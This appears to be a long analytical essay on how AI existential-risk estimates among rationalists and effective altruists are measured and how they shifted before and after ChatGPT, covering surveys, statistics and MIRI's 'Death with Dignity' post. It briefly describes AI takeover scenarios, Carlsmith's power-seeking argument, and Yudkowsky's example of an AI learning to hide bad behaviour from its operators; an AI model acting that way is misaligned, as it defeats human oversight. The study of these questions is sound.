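# How AI Risk Estimates Among Rationalists and Effective Altruists Changed After ChatGPT

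## What a fair comparison of risk estimates over time needs

The rationalist community is a loose network of people and organisations around LessWrong, a forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for discussing reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence. The community includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, which Yudkowsky also founded. People and organisations in the effective altruist (EA) community try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Members choose charities to give to and careers to pursue based on expected impact, and their causes range from global health to the long-run survival of humanity. Many of them fund or do AI safety work.

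Neither community has a membership list. Many people belong to both, and writers often publish the same essay on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The two populations still differ. An effective altruist who works on global health may have no considered view on AI, whereas LessWrong's users have argued about AI catastrophe since the site's first year.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Both communities had already worried about AI for years, so the biggest change was that more people now shared their worry. A commenter on *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, a LessWrong post about terminology, argued that work on existential risk was not popular until ChatGPT, and that the newcomers used the field's vocabulary differently from the original group. The release date is a useful marker of when AI gained mass attention, but a rise in worry between 2021 and late 2023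 is hard to attribute to ChatGPT specifically. GPT-4, a much stronger model, followed within four months, and the rise could have come from either release or from the public argument that followed them.

### What p(doom) can mean

P(doom) is the usual shorthand for a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term apparently goes back to a 2009 LessWrong comment and reached the newspapers in 2023. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second half of that definition, which derives from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, includes futures in which nobody dies. The LessWrong post on terminology gives the example of a future in which AI systems leave humanity the Solar System and keep the other reachable galaxies. Bostrom's definition counts that as an existential catastrophe, but plenty of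 people would not call it doom. The post concludes that someone could consistently hold a p(doom) of 20% and put existential catastrophe above 90%. EA Forum users have polled one another on where to draw the line.

Somewhere between extinction and lost potential lies AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will, with or without extinction. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano published a breakdown of his own views in April 2023 that keeps these outcomes apart. He put AI takeover at 22%. He put the death of most humans within ten years of building powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in those ten years at 46%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, lists him at 46% in a run of individual estimates that it introduces with a figure for extinction. A reader who took the list at face value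 would more than double his probability that most people die. (Its authors do warn that definitions of doom vary and that many experts give no time frame.)

Time limits matter just as much. Someone who says 2% and someone who says 30% may agree completely if the first means the next ten years and the second means the next hundred, because the probability of a fixed outcome can't be higher over ten years than over a hundred. Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), distinguishes readings that cover the next 5 to 10 years from readings that cover 80 to 200, and notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the probability that AI kills us at any time in the future. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of King's post recalled that the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice*, an influential book on existential risk, ran to 2100, and added that most people who now talk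 about p(doom) have not read the book.

King's other distinction is whether the speaker takes powerful AI for granted. A conditional estimate is a probability that assumes something else has happened, such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task that people can. If we ignore catastrophes from weaker systems, the two kinds of number are related by

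p(catastrophe by 2100) = p(AGI by 2100) × p(catastrophe by 2100, given AGI by 2100).

Suppose someone puts the conditional probability at 20% and the chance of AGI by 2100 at 50%, which makes their unconditional estimate 10%. If seeing ChatGPT leads them to raise the chance of AGI by 2100 to 90%, their unconditional estimate rises to 18%, even though their view of how dangerous AGI would be hasn't changed. This can distort any comparison across 2022, since a new AI system may change when people expect powerful AI to arrive without changing what they think it would do.

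An estimate can also be conditional on what people do about the danger. Christiano put the probability of takeover by AI systems that humans build at 15% all things considered, and at about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid it. The first of Yudkowsky's five objections to p(doom), in a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, is that a useful probability of doom would depend on the action taken. *Taboo P(doom)* gives the number another meaning, which people probably intend less often: the probability that a bad outcome is already inevitable.

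### Surveys, named estimates and public advocacy

The evidence about what members of the communities believed consists of anonymous surveys, public estimates by named individuals, and public advocacy such as open letters and calls for a pause.

Anonymous surveys are the best guide to the spread of opinion in a group, because they can reach people who never publish an estimate. They also reduce the pressure to conform. *In partial defence of p(doom)*, which argues that the question is worth asking, concedes that when a group's accepted beliefs are easy to see, people may become unwilling to hold or share different ones. Anonymity makes it easier to share a different belief, but it doesn't make people more willing to hold one. Surveys also cover only those who chose to reply, and if worried people reply more readily, the average will be too high. A constant bias would roughly cancel when we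 compare two years, but the bias may not stay constant, especially when the subject has just become famous.

A named estimate can be compared with the same person's earlier one, which an anonymous survey rarely allows. But who gives numbers, and why, can make the comparison misleading. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* records that the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda refused to give an interviewer his number because he was not confident in it and thought the habit of asking makes off-the-cuff figures seem more important than they are. King believes many people now use a high p(doom) as an ingroup signal, though he labels his whole post speculation. Yudkowsky likens the number's social role to that of an astrological sign.

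Individual estimates are also noisy. Christiano wrote that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without new evidence, and he advised readers to treat his figures as having half a significant digit. If other people's estimates vary as much as his, a rise from 33% to 50% between two interviews is weak evidence that the speaker has changed their mind.

Advocacy shows what people will ask for in public, which is only loosely related to how high they think the risk is. Someone who puts the risk at 10% may think that ample reason to halt AI development, while someone who puts it at 50% may oppose a halt as unenforceable. Advocacy can also change when a person's estimate doesn't, since a call for a pause that looked futile in 2021 could look worth making in 2023.

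Public statements can also lag behind private belief. In 2017 the EA careers organisation 80,000 Hours published a summary that put the risk of a severe, even existential, AI catastrophe within 100 years at between 1% and 10%. In a comment on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a reader who had corresponded privately with researchers objected that most specialists put the probability above 10%. This is weak evidence, since it is one person's account of private correspondence. But if it is even partly right, some of the later rise in public alarm came from people becoming more willing to say what they already believed.

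### Four requirements for claiming a shift

To support the claim that a community became more worried after ChatGPT, researchers need answers collected both before and after its release on 30 November 2022. The answers must be to the same question, come from the same population, and be summarized with the same statistic.

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, advises researchers who measure change to keep the wording of a question the same. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, gave each participant one of three versions of a question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. One version names "future AI advances" as the cause. Another names human inability to control future advanced AI systems, which leaves out disasters that people cause with AI they control. The third also names AI advances in general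 but adds a limit of 100 years. Anyone who compared one version in an early year with another in a later year would be measuring the effect of the different wording as well as any change in opinion.

Even careful organisations can change a survey question's wording by accident. The General Social Survey, which has tracked American attitudes since 1972, first asked about marriage for same-sex couples in 1988. Rosenfeld (2023), in *An Addendum about unintentional GSS wording changes*, describes noticing an apparent new split in that variable in recent data releases and traces it to an unintended wording change.

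Questions need to keep the same wording over time, but that may not be enough, because words can change meaning. A proposed pension of $200 a month was lavish in the 1930s but would be miserly today, so the same question about it would now measure something different. "Doom" may also have changed meaning if newcomers after ChatGPT used it differently, which is a reason to prefer questions that spell out the outcome.

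Requiring the same population rules out many comparisons. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a question adapted from the survey of AI researchers to the audience of an event at Harvard University, and discusses why the two sets of answers differed. The audience was self-selected and came from a different population. The question had an added parenthetical containing the word "unimpeded", and respondents chose from ranges instead of typing a number. More than two years had also passed, during which AI improved a great deal. Only this last difference relates to time, and the data can't separate its effect from those of the others.

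The two standard ways to keep the population the same are to ask a new sample the same question each time (a repeated cross-section) or to ask the same people each time (a panel). A repeated cross-section can show that a group's average has moved, but this may be a composition effect, in which the group's membership changed and no one changed their mind. Even if people did change their minds, it can't show whether many members of a community changed their p(doom) a little or a few changed it a lot. *Simulating change*, a study of political beliefs over the life course, points out that earlier research could not distinguish these two kinds of change.

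Panels are better for answering that question, but they have problems too. Pew Research Center notes that a panel's membership commonly changes as some people drop out and others join. Repeated questioning might also alter people's answers, an effect known as panel conditioning, though Pew's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (2021) found that it added no significant error to Pew's own estimates. A person who answers differently the second time has not necessarily changed their mind. Smith and Stephenson's *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments* notes that researchers use the same design both to calculate measurement error and to measure true change. Because Christiano's figure moves so much from day to day, a panel on AI risk would ideally include a second round a week or two after the first, to show how much answers vary when nothing has happened.

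Each survey's fieldwork dates need checking because results are published later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports answers collected in 2023 but was published in January 2024, and a survey published in early 2023 may well report opinions from before ChatGPT. A comparison needs at least one survey round before ChatGPT's release and one after. Distinguishing a steady rise that began in 2020 from a jump in December 2022 requires at least two rounds before the release.

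### Mean and median

The choice of statistic matters because estimates of AI risk tend to be lopsided, with many low answers and a few very high ones. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, so a few answers near 100% can raise it far above the typical respondent's estimate.

A fair comparison needs the same statistic in every year, either the median or the mean, chosen before anyone sees which one moved. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose five people answer 2%, 4%, 5%, 9% and 80%, for a median of 5% and a mean of 20%. Two years later, the same five answer 4%, 8%, 10%, 13% and 60%. The median has doubled to 10%, but the mean has fallen to 19% because the drop from 80% to 60% outweighs the other four people's increases. Both figures are valid, but the median reflects the typical respondent, while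 the mean also depends on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are.

### Three measures of a gap

To tell whether the communities and everyone else moved closer together, we also need a measure of the distance between two probabilities. Suppose the median outsider's estimate rises from 5% to 10% over some years, while the median community member's rises from 10% to 20%. The gap grows from 5 to 10 percentage points, but the community member's estimate is still twice the outsider's.

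| Measure of the gap | 5% against 10% | 10% against 20% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 5 | 10 | doubles |
| Ratio | 2 | 2 | none |
| Log-odds | 0.75 | 0.81 | up by about 9% |

The first two rows use only subtraction and division. The log-odds gap is the difference between the natural logarithms of the two odds, where the odds for a probability p are p / (1 − p). Probabilities of 5%, 10% and 20% give odds of 1 to 19, 1 to 9 and 1 to 4, so the gap is ln(19/9) ≈ 0.75 at the start and ln(9/4) ≈ 0.81 at the end.

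Percentage points suit questions about how much expected harm two people disagree over, but they make disagreements between small probabilities look very small. Estimates of 0.1% and 1% are less than one point apart, though one person thinks the catastrophe is ten times as likely as the other does. The ratio shows that difference, but it depends on which outcome we count. If two people put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and 10%, the ratio is 2, but their chances of no catastrophe are 95% and 90%, and that ratio is barely above 1. The difference in log-odds is the same size for both outcomes.

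By Bayes' rule, if two people learn the same fact and agree on how strongly it favours catastrophe, their log-odds shift by the same amount, so the gap between their log-odds stays constant. Evidence strong enough to move the outsider from 5% to 10% would move the community member from 10% to 19%. In the invented example the community member ends at 20%, so the two have moved almost exactly as they would have if they had interpreted the same evidence in the same way, even though the gap in percentage points has doubled.

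This reasoning applies only partly to groups. If every member's log-odds shift by the same amount, the log-odds of the group's median estimate shift by that amount too (exactly, if the number of members is odd), but the log-odds of its mean estimate generally do not. Another reason to calculate this gap from medians is that individual answers of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite log-odds.

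## Setting the starting point: community estimates in 2020 and 2021

The best evidence about what people in these communities believed before ChatGPT comes from two surveys of researchers who worked on AI risk. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports answers from August 2020, and *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports answers from May 2021. The two groups of respondents probably overlapped and the questions were similar, but the median answer was 10% in the first survey and either 20% or 30% in the second, which asked two questions. Opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in nine months, so most of the difference probably comes from who replied and how the surveyors asked.

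Both surveys covered people who work on AI safety, so the "community estimates" for 2020 and 2021 are estimates by specialists rather than by the communities as a whole. These specialists have probably thought harder about the risk than a typical LessWrong reader, but they may also have chosen their career because the risk already seemed high to them.

### August 2020: a median of 10%

Clarke and colleagues wrote to 135 researchers. Some were independent and the rest worked at AI safety and governance organisations, including MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of EA causes. Of these researchers, 75 (56%) replied.

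Respondents picked from a list of percentages the one closest to their own probability for "an existential catastrophe due to AI (at any point in time)". The median was 10% and the mean 23%. For a catastrophe within 50 years, the median was 5% and the mean 12%. Respondents also estimated the risk if longtermists (people who give great moral weight to the far future), effective altruists and rationalists did no further work on AI safety and governance. The median was then 25% and the mean 32%, which suggests that respondents expected this work to remove much of the risk.

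Under the survey's broad definition, a catastrophe counted as due to AI if it "could have been avoided had humanity's development, deployment or governance of AI been otherwise". This covers a war that would not have happened without AI, and a future in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the survey post pointed out that the definition technically also includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a safe AGI would have prevented if anyone had built one by then. The organisers replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have made this clear in the instructions.

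Most of the survey was about which kinds of AI catastrophe were likeliest. Assuming that some catastrophe due to AI had happened, the median respondent put 50% on three scenarios in which AI systems pursue goals that people did not intend, a problem known as misalignment. War, deliberate misuse and unlisted scenarios shared the rest. Half of the headline median would be 5%, which is a very rough figure for catastrophe from misalignment alone. (Medians don't multiply exactly, and some of the unlisted scenarios may involve misalignment too.)

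Readers can easily lose track of a definition this broad. In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, the blogger Scott Alexander first reported the median correctly as about a 10% chance of AI-related catastrophe, with individual answers ranging from 0.1% to 100%. In his closing remarks, he described the 10% as the probability that unaligned AI will result in human extinction, a much narrower outcome.

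### May 2021: medians of 20% and 30%

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, ran the second survey to test a claim of his that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had offered to bet against. Bensinger was the reader who objected in the comments on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that most specialists put the risk above 10%. He had written a more exact version of this claim in 2017, saying that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, DeepMind and OpenAI would give a probability above 10% to a permanent and drastic loss of value caused by researchers' failure to solve some technical safety problem.

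He sent it to about 117 people: MIRI's research team, people who had recently left OpenAI, and researchers working on long-term AI topics at OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy. He received 44 replies (about 38%).

Bensinger asked how likely respondents thought it was that "the overall value of the future" would be "drastically less than it could have been" because of each of two causes. The cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" in the research question and "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended" in the misalignment question. In a note on the research question, he told respondents to compare our future with that of a similar world that made a huge effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working for the equivalent of 200 years before AGI arrived.

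The research question had a median of 20% and a mean of about 30%. The misalignment question had a median of 30% and a mean of about 40%. In replies to readers of *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*, Bensinger also gave the means by organisation:

| Stated affiliation | Research question | Misalignment question |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 70% | 80% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 39% | 39% |
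| Open Philanthropy | 16% | 35% |
| FHI | 19% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 13% | 21% |

Only 27 respondents named an affiliation, so each row describes a handful of people. None of them named DeepMind.

Among safety and strategy researchers who named one of Bensinger's five organisations, 11 of 19 (58%) gave the research question more than 10%, below the 80% he had claimed. If the true share were 80% and the 19 were a random sample, a count of 11 or fewer would occur only about 2% of the time. Bensinger thought the field had partly shifted since 2017, but he also took the result as a reason to doubt his original claim.

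The respondents' comments show how much their answers depended on how they read the question. One person answered 50% to the misalignment question, but noted that the wording might cover futures in which advanced AI never arrives, and that their answer on a narrower reading would be about 15%. Another answered 56% and said that a literal reading would give 38%. A third wasn't sure whether "drastically less than it could have been" covered a future that was far better than the present but could have been better still, and tried to give an answer between the two readings.

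### How the two teams explained the gap

After Bensinger published his results, an organiser of the 2020 survey posted its main figures in the comments and pointed out that they were unexpectedly lower than his. The 2020 question covered war and misuse as well as misalignment, and anyone with consistent beliefs should give the broader outcome at least as high a probability as the narrower one.

The organiser thought several causes had combined to produce the difference between the two surveys. Some respondents in 2020 may have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, despite the definition, whereas a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been sounds more likely. MIRI staff also made up a larger share of the respondents in Bensinger's survey, with 5 of the 27 people who named an affiliation, compared with 1 of 43 in 2020. The organiser also mentioned random noise.

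Noise alone is unlikely to explain the gap of about 17 percentage points between the two means (23% and 40%). If everyone had answered either 0% or 100%, the largest possible spread, the standard error of the difference would be about 9 points. The real answers were less spread out, so a 17-point gap would be surprising if both groups were random samples from one population answering the same question.

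Bensinger replied that even respondents from outside MIRI had given surprisingly high answers, and pointed to the answer scale. He had let people type in any probability, while respondents in 2020 chose from 33 options, of which fourteen were below 10% and only two were above 90%. He argued that having so many options at the low end makes low answers seem normal. The middle option was 20%, so anyone who took the middle of the list as a moderate view would have answered well below 50%. Bensinger thought it mattered less that the low options came first, although on his screen he had to scroll down three pages to see options as high as 65%.

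The 2020 team used a list because people reason poorly about very small probabilities when they have to supply the number themselves. Either method could distort the answers, and the size of the effect is unknown because neither team tried both formats on the same people.

The teams had also recruited differently. The 2020 survey went to more small organisations and to more groups for which advanced AI was not the main focus, and its organisers wanted people who had taken time to form their own views on existential risk from AI. Bensinger wanted anyone who researched long-term AI topics, and he included OpenAI. That inclusion can't explain his higher averages, since the respondents who named OpenAI gave the lowest mean on both questions. (Former OpenAI staff may be a different matter, as they could be among those who named no affiliation.)

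Bensinger warned that respondents who had followed the forum argument might have anchored on it, and that some might have wanted to please a surveyor who they knew rated the risk highly. Social pressure could also push answers down. One participant in the 2020 survey recalled feeling uneasy about entering 65% when they expected reputable effective altruists to say 10%, because they didn't want to make the community look weird. This person entered 65% anyway, but others may have lowered their answers.

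### Removing MIRI from the average

MIRI's share is the only one of these explanations whose effect we can calculate. On the misalignment question, 44 respondents had a mean of 40.1%, and the five who said they worked at MIRI had a mean of 80%. Counting 100% as 1, the calculation is:

- All 44 answers add up to 44 × 0.401 ≈ 17.64.
- The five MIRI answers add up to 5 × 0.80 = 4.00.
- The other 39 answers add up to 13.64, so their mean is 13.64 / 39 ≈ 35%.

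One respondent gave ranges instead of single numbers, but leaving that person out does not change the rounded result.

This calculation assumes that none of the 17 respondents who named no affiliation worked at MIRI. Some of them may well have, since their mean was about 45%, compared with 28% for the 22 people who named another organisation. If MIRI staff made up the same share of these 17 as of the other 27 respondents, there would be about three of them, and removing three more answers of 80% would lower the mean to 31%. If five or six of the 17 were MIRI staff with answers around 80%, that would explain the whole difference and put the mean outside MIRI at 28%. This is possible, but it would mean that ten or eleven of the 17 MIRI researchers who received the survey replied, a much higher rate than the 38% overall.

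A fair comparison also excludes MIRI staff from the 2020 survey. Only one respondent named MIRI as their affiliation, and if that person answered 80%, excluding them would lower the mean from 23% to 22%. Another 32 people named no affiliation, so some of them may also have worked at MIRI. The gap between the two surveys' means then falls from 17 points to between 6 and 13. On these assumptions, MIRI's larger share of respondents in 2021 accounts for between a quarter and two thirds of the gap.

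MIRI respondents account for much less of the gap in medians. People who named an organisation other than MIRI had a median of 26% on the misalignment question, compared with 30% for all respondents and 10% in 2020. Their median on the research question was 10%, the same as in 2020, but that question covers only catastrophes that more technical research would have prevented.

### Published estimates from the same period

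In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the probability of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about 10% over the next 100 years. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the numbers are meant to show the right order of magnitude. On that reading, 10% could mean anything from about 3% to 30%.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, reached about 5% by 2070 for one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems that people have lost control over permanently disempower humanity. (He had raised this to over 10% by May 2022.) His argument has six premises:

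1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage.
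5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, then multiplied the six to get the probability that all of them were true. The result is sensitive to small changes, since raising six probabilities from 61% to 75% raises their product from 5% to 18%. Bensinger suspected that the method had produced too low a number, because a long chain of steps can make a likely outcome look unlikely, and because the outcome might happen even if one of the premises were false. Carlsmith replied that estimating a claim's probability without breaking it into steps can hide how many things have to go wrong. He considered his numbers uncertain and gave a range from 0.1% to 40%. Nate Soares of MIRI, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential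 risk?”*, called Carlsmith's 5% estimate much too low.

Ord's estimate of 10% covers a century and Carlsmith's 5% runs only to 2070, so the two are closer than they look. Carlsmith's figure equals the 2020 survey's median for the next 50 years, and Ord's equals its median with no time limit. Aird (2020), who compiled a database of existential risk estimates, warned that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers, which makes this agreement weaker evidence. Other estimates in the database were much further apart. James Fodor, replying to Ord, put the risk from unaligned AI over the next 100 years at 0.05%, though he considered only one route to catastrophe. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the probability of an AI-induced existential catastrophe at 50%, with no time limit.

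Aird knew the public estimates well, and they led him to expect much lower answers than Bensinger received. Before seeing the results, he predicted a median of 6% and a mean of 14% on the research question, less than half of the actual figures. Bensinger attributed the gap to pessimists being less willing to publish their numbers, for fear of sounding like cranks or causing a panic. But Aird objected that earlier anonymous surveys, including the one from 2020, had also produced lower answers than Bensinger's. If publicity were the main reason for low estimates, those surveys should have produced high answers too. This is a good objection, and Bensinger's sample or method was probably unusual in some way, even if pessimists were also reluctant to publish.

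### How wide the starting range is

| Estimate | Outcome | Time limit | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, August 2020 | Any existential catastrophe due to AI | None | 10% | 23% |
| Clarke and colleagues, August 2020 | Any existential catastrophe due to AI | 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| Bensinger, May 2021 | Drastic loss of value from too little technical safety research | None | 20% | 30% |
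| Bensinger, May 2021 | Drastic loss of value from misalignment | None | 30% | 40% |

The starting point for specialists' risk estimates with no time limit is a median between 10% and 30%, or a mean between 23% and 40%. In log-odds, the gap between 10% and 30% is 1.35, nearly twice the gap between 5% and 10%. If a survey of similar people after ChatGPT found a median of 20%, worry would appear to have doubled compared with the 2020 survey, but fallen by a third compared with Bensinger's misalignment question.

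The 2020 survey is the better baseline for most purposes. It had more respondents and a higher response rate, it depended less on a single organisation, and it covered existential catastrophe from AI in general, as most later surveys do. Its weakness is the answer scale, which may have lowered its median. A later survey that lets people enter any number could therefore produce a higher median even if nobody had become more worried.

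## Dating MIRI's pessimism: "Death with Dignity" came before ChatGPT

MIRI's staff gave the highest risk estimates in the 2021 survey, and over the next year the organisation's leaders became much more open about their pessimism. On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post announcing a new MIRI strategy called "Death With Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve misalignment, and that people should instead help it die with slightly more dignity. The post drew more than 500 comments.

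ChatGPT came out eight months after "Death with Dignity", so it can't have caused the post. MIRI's leaders had already been publishing much the same pessimistic views before the post.

### From a failed research programme to "incredibly grim"

In December 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* that MIRI's main research effort had "largely failed". The effort began in 2017 and aimed to find new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the step-by-step error correction used to train nearly all modern AI systems. Soares meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main work. He wasn't sure whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

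Part of the problem was that Soares thought the work was moving too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive. MIRI's leaders had lost faith in their own approach and remained "quite pessimistic" about most of what other alignment researchers were proposing. A year earlier they had reported steady progress, though with disappointing concrete results, which suggests that much of the loss of hope happened during 2020. But MIRI gave no probability of catastrophe in the update, so we know its leaders became more pessimistic but not by how much.

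In early September 2021, Yudkowsky answered questions from invited participants in an online chat, and MIRI published the transcript that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. One participant asked what he would have all safety researchers work on if he could decide. Yudkowsky replied that the first answer that came to mind was "I don't know". He thought the situation looked "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone. He still hoped for a "miracle", meaning a surprise that proved part of his thinking wrong in humanity's favour, and he suggested that preparing for one probably looked like trying to die with more dignity. MIRI published that phrase more than four months before the April post.

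MIRI then published a series of debates between Yudkowsky and other researchers, including Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah. The series ended on 2 March 2022 with *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022). Yudkowsky used "dignity" or a variant in at least six of the published conversations. In one, he imagined an early AI system that had learned to avoid behaviour its operators would detect as bad. He said that if the operators took this as a warning and backed off, that would be death with an unrealistic amount of dignity. He expected them instead to congratulate themselves on having such a good AI.

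### What the April post argues

Yudkowsky began by saying that MIRI had not solved alignment and that Christiano's proposals had no chance of working in time. He thought research into the internal workings of AI models would at best let someone at an AI company warn that a system might be planning to deceive its operators. The company's managers would carry on anyway, he thought, because the warning would be uncertain, there would be no known fix, and competitors would be close behind. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped, he expected another company to destroy the world about a year later.

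If the chance of survival is close to zero, doubling it leaves it close to zero, so people may struggle to stay motivated. Yudkowsky therefore proposed judging efforts by how much they raise the log-odds of survival. One unit of dignity is one bit, or a doubling of the odds. Raising the chance of survival from 0.01% to 0.02% adds about one bit, and so does raising it from 50% to 67%.

One reader pointed out that this measure can lead to bad choices about gambles. Suppose a project has an even chance of leaving humanity with a 0.1% or a 1% probability of survival. The overall probability is 0.55%, which is better than a certain 0.5%. But the average of the two log-odds corresponds to a probability of only about 0.32%, so someone who maximised average log-odds would reject the gamble. This is a sound objection to treating log-odds as the ultimate goal. It matters less if, as another commenter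 put it, maximising dignity is just a way to reframe maximising the probability of survival that guards against wishful thinking. When the options are fixed probabilities, both measures rank them in the same order.

In much of the post, Yudkowsky argued that despair does not justify convenient assumptions or desperate plans. Someone with a clever plan might say that everyone will die if it fails, so they may as well act as though it will work. Yudkowsky answered that people who reason like this rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Someone who makes three independent assumptions, each 10% likely to be true, is planning for a situation that is only 0.1% likely to be real. He also thought that in such an unfamiliar field, a plan that looks 40% likely to work has essentially no chance, and that desperate plans usually do harm.

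He argued against lying on similar grounds. If people who wanted to save the world deceived everyone else about the odds, nobody would have reason to trust them when a real opportunity appeared. A commenter objected that breaking an ethical rule would be right if it improved the odds of survival by even one in 100,000. Another replied that most people misjudge whether an action would have such an effect, and often misjudge whether it would help or hurt.

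Yudkowsky returned to the difficulty of alignment in *AGI Ruin*, published in June 2022. He asked only for good reason to believe that an AGI powerful enough to be of decisive use would not kill everyone, and he was willing to count any survivors as a success. He thought even this was too difficult for humanity as things stood, though he didn't claim it was impossible in principle. His pessimism was therefore about extinction alone, while the 2020 survey's median of 10% covered any existential catastrophe, so he disagreed with the typical respondent by even more than the difference between their numbers.

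### Which parts were a joke

The April post ends with an imagined reader asking whether it is all an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky replies "Why, of course!", then tells the reader to decide what to believe by working out what is true. Many readers were unsure, and Rob Bensinger posted a clarification that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed. Bensinger wrote that, as far as he knew, only the title and the answer about April Fools' Day were jokes. The title was a joke because neither a high p(doom) nor a way of thinking about one is a strategy. He said Yudkowsky's references to a 0% chance were loose language, but that the post otherwise stated Yudkowsky's views honestly.

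Bensinger also addressed what the title might mean for MIRI as an organisation. He said that a plurality of the research leadership, weighted by their influence on decisions, did think humanity's chances were very low. He denied that MIRI had given up on reducing the risk or would require its researchers to think in terms of dignity. He also said that not everyone on the research team put the chance of success below about 5%; three of the five MIRI respondents in his 2021 survey had put the risk from misalignment at 70% or lower.

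Readers outside the community have taken the post differently. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* says Yudkowsky "half-jokingly argued" that we should accept our fate. The post was partly joking in its presentation, but Yudkowsky explicitly rejected the idea of accepting our fate. He first imagined being asked whether dying with dignity meant accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight, and he called that ridiculous because it would not improve the odds of survival.

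### Objections to the framing

Many of the objections on LessWrong were to the framing. One much-discussed comment said that adopting death with dignity as a goal would be emotionally the same as giving up. Within about a week, the user landfish made this case at greater length in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. The title comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which a losing player's "outs" are the unlikely draws that could still win the game. Good players look for their outs and plan around getting one.

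Landfish considered this the same strategy as Yudkowsky's under a better name. "Dying with dignity" usually brings to mind terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives, and landfish found that association demotivating. Landfish also reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation because Yudkowsky constantly insisted that every plan would fail. This is second-hand evidence about one person, but it suggests that the harm was real.

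Critics replied that nobody knows all of humanity's outs the way a card player knows their deck. They argued that people who wrongly believe they have found the only way to win may do something destructive, and that a few such people would be enough to outweigh the benefit of motivating everyone else. Landfish answered that people drawn to rash plans tend to carry them out badly, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The example isn't very reassuring, because the cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people.

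Another commenter defended the original phrase on practical grounds. People comparing two plans may see no difference in the chance of survival, because both look hopeless, but still be able to tell which is more dignified. That gives them a way to choose, but only if their sense of dignity matches what would help. People probably also vary in how they respond to each slogan.

A hostile reception of the framing is poor evidence that the community rejected the estimate of the risk. Landfish, for example, disliked the phrase but accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that survival was very unlikely.

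### A new belief or new candour?

Yudkowsky may have written the post because he had recently lost hope, or because he had decided to speak openly about a loss of hope that had happened earlier. Bensinger guessed that the post came when it did because Yudkowsky and Soares had gradually become gloomier over the years and less confident about what to do, and had come to believe that more candid conversation would improve humanity's chances.

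Some evidence suggests that their beliefs changed. Yudkowsky wrote in the post that he had fought hardest when the probability of survival seemed nearer 50%, though he didn't say when that was. In 2014 the *Financial Times* reported that Soares saw only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. According to Bensinger, Soares later raised his estimate of humanity's chances to at least 10% after a conference in Puerto Rico, where he was impressed by the cooperation between important people in the field, then lowered it when he became disillusioned with them. If the newspaper paraphrased him accurately, he was about as pessimistic in 2022 as in 2014.

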